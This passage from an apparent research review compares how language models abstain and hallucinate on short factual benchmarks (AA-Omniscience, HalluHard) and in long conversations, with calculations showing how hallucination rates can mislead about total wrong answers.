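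ConfChat raised accuracy at the first turn by 1.3 points on average. Over later turns, accuracy stayed fairly stable under persuasion and was higher than with two other defences. One of these, a prompt reminding the model to be careful of users who mislead it, did worst. The other, CARG, writes a confidence percentage next to each of the model's earlier replies in the history. CARG did better than the reminder, which suggests that confidence percentages left in the context can help a model at later turns. This would also be relevant to models trained with RLCR, which write such percentages themselves.

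The accuracy gain at the first turn is about one fewer wrong answer per 100 questions. At later turns, the model benefits from resisting bad objections, but the method could also make it resist good ones, since it gives extra weight to the first answer whether that answer is right or wrong. ConfChat is slower than normal decoding because MTCal has to assess several candidates for every token. It also needs access to hidden states, so for a closed model, only a company with access to the model's internals could use it. Neither MTCal nor ConfChat trains the language model to express doubt.

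### Missing information or missing knowledge?

RLAAR and ICPO test whether a model notices that it needs information the user hasn't yet given, which the user can usually supply in the next message. MTCal deals with facts that the model should know from its training but may have wrong, and asking the user for more detail won't correct those. A model could learn to wait for every detail of a maths problem and still name the wrong winner of an award without hedging. Li lists factual question answering as future work, and Wang and colleagues plan to test ICPO outside mathematics.

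| Study | Trained part | Length | Tasks | Problem to detect | Silent factual errors counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li (RLAAR) | Language model | Up to 5 pieces, one per turn, in training | Maths and coding; also tested on database queries and software tools | Missing task information | No |
| Wang and colleagues (ICPO) | Language model | 1 turn in training, several in testing | Maths | Missing task information | No |
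| *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (MTCal, ConfChat) | Small network; language model unchanged | Up to 5 turns | Factual questions with answers of 1 to 4 words | Missing or wrong knowledge | No; calibration and accuracy only |
| Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari | Small add-on to the language model | 1 turn; up to 4,096 tokens in training and 16,000 in testing | Questions about documents | Evidence missing from the context | Confident wrong answers, but not in conversation |

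## Do commercial models that decline more make fewer silent errors in long conversations?

Most of those experiments compare an open model before and after training. Nobody outside the companies can do that with commercial models, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers disclose little about how they train them. But people hold long conversations with commercial models, and some of these models decline far more often than others. If declining prevents silent errors in conversation, the models that decline most on short questions should also make fewer errors when they write at length. Comparing the models gives observational evidence, since they also differ in many other ways.

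### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 short questions about business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. For one question, models had to give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton). The models had no documents or web search. The researchers told them to give just the answer, but also that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

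A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "25" is partially correct. If a model says it doesn't know and then guesses, the grader counts the reply as not attempted. Because the prompt also leaves little room for hedging, the number of "incorrect" replies is close to the number of silent errors on single questions.

With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the two main scores are:

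index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so under Kalai and colleagues' rule a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions that the model didn't get right gives the share of all questions that it answered wrongly.

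This makes the rate easy to misread. Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 40/80 = 50%. A larger model gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10, so its rate is 30/40 = 75%. The small model has the lower rate but gives ten more wrong answers.

The same thing happens with real models. The table's first two columns are per 100 questions. The wrong answers, the last column and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published scores.

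| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate (%) | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26 | 42 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49 | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64 | 50 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 81 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 42 | 91 | 56 |

(The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash comes from a later leaderboard by Artificial Analysis and its hallucination rate from TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. The row assumes that both refer to the same reasoning setting.)

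Gemini 3 Flash almost never declined, so it had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5, but it made fewer errors because it had more factual knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku made the fewest errors of the five models because it answered fewer questions, since the answers it gave were right no more often than GPT-5's. But Haiku had much less factual knowledge, so it may still have been good at declining questions it would have gotten wrong. Testing this would require making it guess on the questions it declined, as Zong and colleagues did with other models.

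Even so, Haiku's index was about −6, so it would have scored higher by declining every question. Jackson and colleagues found only three models with an index above zero. A very low hallucination rate can also be a sign that a model can answer few questions correctly. On one version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

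### The newest models

Version 1.1 of the benchmark has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, corrected others and added new ones, so scores aren't comparable with those from the first version.

In early November 2026, the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Carbon also had the best index, 54, at its high reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, with an index of 46 at its maximum setting.

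These scores are enough to estimate how many wrong answers the two leading models gave. Fable's index is its 68 right answers minus its wrong ones, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's index of 54 and rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and between four and five wrong ones. Carbon therefore gave about nine fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones. For most purposes that is a good trade, and it is the best evidence here that a commercial model can decline often and still be useful. Argon was even more cautious. It wasn't among the top three by index, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%, and it must have declined or only partly answered about half of the questions.

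*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), an article on a trade site, gives a lower figure for Carbon. It doesn't mention the reasoning setting and refers to an update on 7 November, so the 4.2% may come from a different setting or a later run. The figure is also suspiciously close to Argon's 4%. Until Artificial Analysis's own results confirm it, 11% is the better figure. The article also treats the rate as a share of all questions. It says Grok 4.2 hallucinates on roughly 22% of them, but Artificial Analysis's 22% for Grok 4.20 is a share of the questions it didn't get right.

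Kalai and colleagues complained that benchmarks reward guessing, and at least one company has changed that incentive. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and half of the rest wrong, one more wrong answer lowers its score about 3.3 times as much as one more right answer raises it, so a guess helps only if it has at least a 77% chance of being right. For a weaker model that gets 20% right and half of the rest wrong, the threshold is about 48%. Developers who want to rank high therefore have a reason to teach their best models to decline, though 85% of the score comes from other tests.

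### Invented artworks and obscure real ones

The questions in AA-Omniscience are about things that exist. Fan and colleagues, who built the three-turn HalluHard benchmark, tested separately whether models decline more readily when the subject is made up. They wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Two groups were about invented artworks and invented research papers. Two more used the same question templates for real but obscure artworks and papers, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other three groups covered extremely obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science.

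The subject area made little difference. But in both art and research, models were more likely to decline when the item was invented and more likely to make something up when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that models easily recognize an invented title as unknown because it matches nothing in the training data. In their account, the data contains some information about an obscure real item, so a model has a chance of guessing correctly and tends to try.

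If they are right, tests with invented items make models look safer than they are. People mostly ask about real things, and in a long conversation they often follow up by asking for a detail of something the model partly knows, such as the year of a lesser-known court ruling. In the experiment, models were most likely to guess on questions like these.

Models also declined much more often on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers, though the comparison is loose because the long tasks use different questions and require citations. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model that can't answer a short question can simply decline, while in a reply with a dozen claims it would have to omit or hedge only the ones it is unsure of. A high refusal rate on short questions doesn't show that a model can single out those claims.

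### Does reasoning make models decline more?

Some commercial models let the user switch off the chain of reasoning they write before replying, which allows a closer comparison than one between different companies' models. On the 350 short questions, GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure real items. DeepSeek's models declined less often with reasoning. Fan and colleagues contrast their GPT-5.2 result with *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which found that adding reasoning reduces abstention.

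One possible explanation is that the two studies test different kinds of abstention. The subtitle of *AbstentionBench* refers to unanswerable questions, while a question about who created an obscure painting has an answer, which the model may or may not know. That can't explain the difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, which answered the same questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know, but training is an equally good explanation. Liang and colleagues' small model almost stopped declining after reinforcement learning without unanswerable questions, and it declined often when the reward favoured declining. If OpenAI rewarded "I don't know" while training GPT-5.2 to reason and DeepSeek didn't do the same for its model, the results would look much the same.

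In HalluHard's long answers, reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate, the share of claims that were false or unsupported, from 58.8% to 53.8% in GPT-5.2 and from 71.8% to 64.8% in GPT-5. DeepSeek's rate was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it. GPT-5.2 also declined more on short questions when it reasoned, while DeepSeek did not. This fits the idea that readiness to decline carries over to conversation. But reasoning may also help a model recall facts or catch its own mistakes, and two families of models are too few to separate these effects.

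More reasoning can also produce longer answers, which contain more claims that could be false. The table gives results for the legal questions at different reasoning settings. The researchers took up to five claims from each of 300 replies. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Claims sampled | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
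| GPT-5.2 | none | 1,267 | 46.4 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 1,449 | 28.8 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 1,472 | 33.5 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 1,477 | 25.7 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 1,184 | 46.2 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 1,389 | 44.7 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 1,454 | 44.8 | 651 |

For someone reading a long conversation, the number of hallucinated claims matters more than the hallucination rate. Opus 4.5 had a slightly lower rate at the high setting than at the low one, but it made about 19% more hallucinated claims because it made more claims overall. The true increase may be larger, since the sample includes at most five claims per reply. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell enough to reduce the number of hallucinated claims as well.

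### Comparing the two benchmarks

The table compares three of the several models with results on both AA-Omniscience and HalluHard, and the pattern might look different with the others included. The HalluHard figures are for models without web search, averaged over the benchmark's four subject areas.

| Model | AA-Omniscience: right answers (%) | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate (%) | HalluHard: hallucination rate (%) |
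|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 39 | 81 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 91 | 69.5 |

Of these three models, Haiku has by far the best rate on short questions and the worst in conversations. Much of this reversal comes from the different denominators, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that declining doesn't help in long conversations. HalluHard divides by the number of claims a model made, so declining a question adds no claims and doesn't improve the rate. The closest equivalent on AA-Omniscience is the share of attempted answers that are right, and Haiku is last of the three on that measure too. Haiku could still have made fewer false claims in total than the other two if it made fewer claims overall, but the published averages don't include these totals.

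General capability also affects the comparison. Within each family, larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard. The rate fell from 85.1% in GPT-5-nano to 75.9% in GPT-5-mini and 71.8% in GPT-5, all without reasoning, and from 79.5% in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% in Opus 4.5. A small model that declines readily can therefore do worse in conversation than a large one that rarely declines, because the small model knows less. On AA-Omniscience, larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Fan and colleagues cite Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that larger models generally hallucinate less when a task calls for an answer, but not necessarily when it calls for a refusal.

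GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are a better pair to compare, since Gemini answered more questions correctly on AA-Omniscience but declined less often. On HalluHard, Gemini's rate was about five points higher. We would expect this if declining helps in conversation, but with only one pair, many other differences between the models could explain the gap. The reasoning settings may not match either, because HalluHard used each model's default while AA-Omniscience ran GPT-5 at high.

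Both sets of figures exclude web search, which many people use. With search, GPT-5 answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, so a model rarely needs to decline a short question whose answer is easy to find. On HalluHard, hallucination rates stayed high even with search. Search also makes companies harder to compare, because their search tools differ. Claude more often cited encyclopedic sources, and GPT research papers. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

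The one report of a direct link in finished products comes from Voss, who cites an October 2026 study by First Page Sage, a marketing agency. The study found that platforms that declined more often also hallucinated less overall, but Voss gives no figures for this link. We would also expect some link from arithmetic alone.

Long conversations also require a model to notice when the context lacks a fact, and AA-Omniscience doesn't test this because it supplies no context. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, from August 2026, uses 204 questions to test whether models fabricate evidence for a statistic that a document doesn't contain. The relevant text is at the beginning, middle or end of the model's context window. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the first version of AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but it wasn't among the three models with the lowest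 hallucination rates, which ranged from 17% to 25%. So a model can be very good at noticing that a document lacks a fact without being among the best at admitting what it doesn't know from memory. *HALC-Bench* uses long contexts but not conversations, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would do as well at noticing that a user never mentioned a fact in forty turns.
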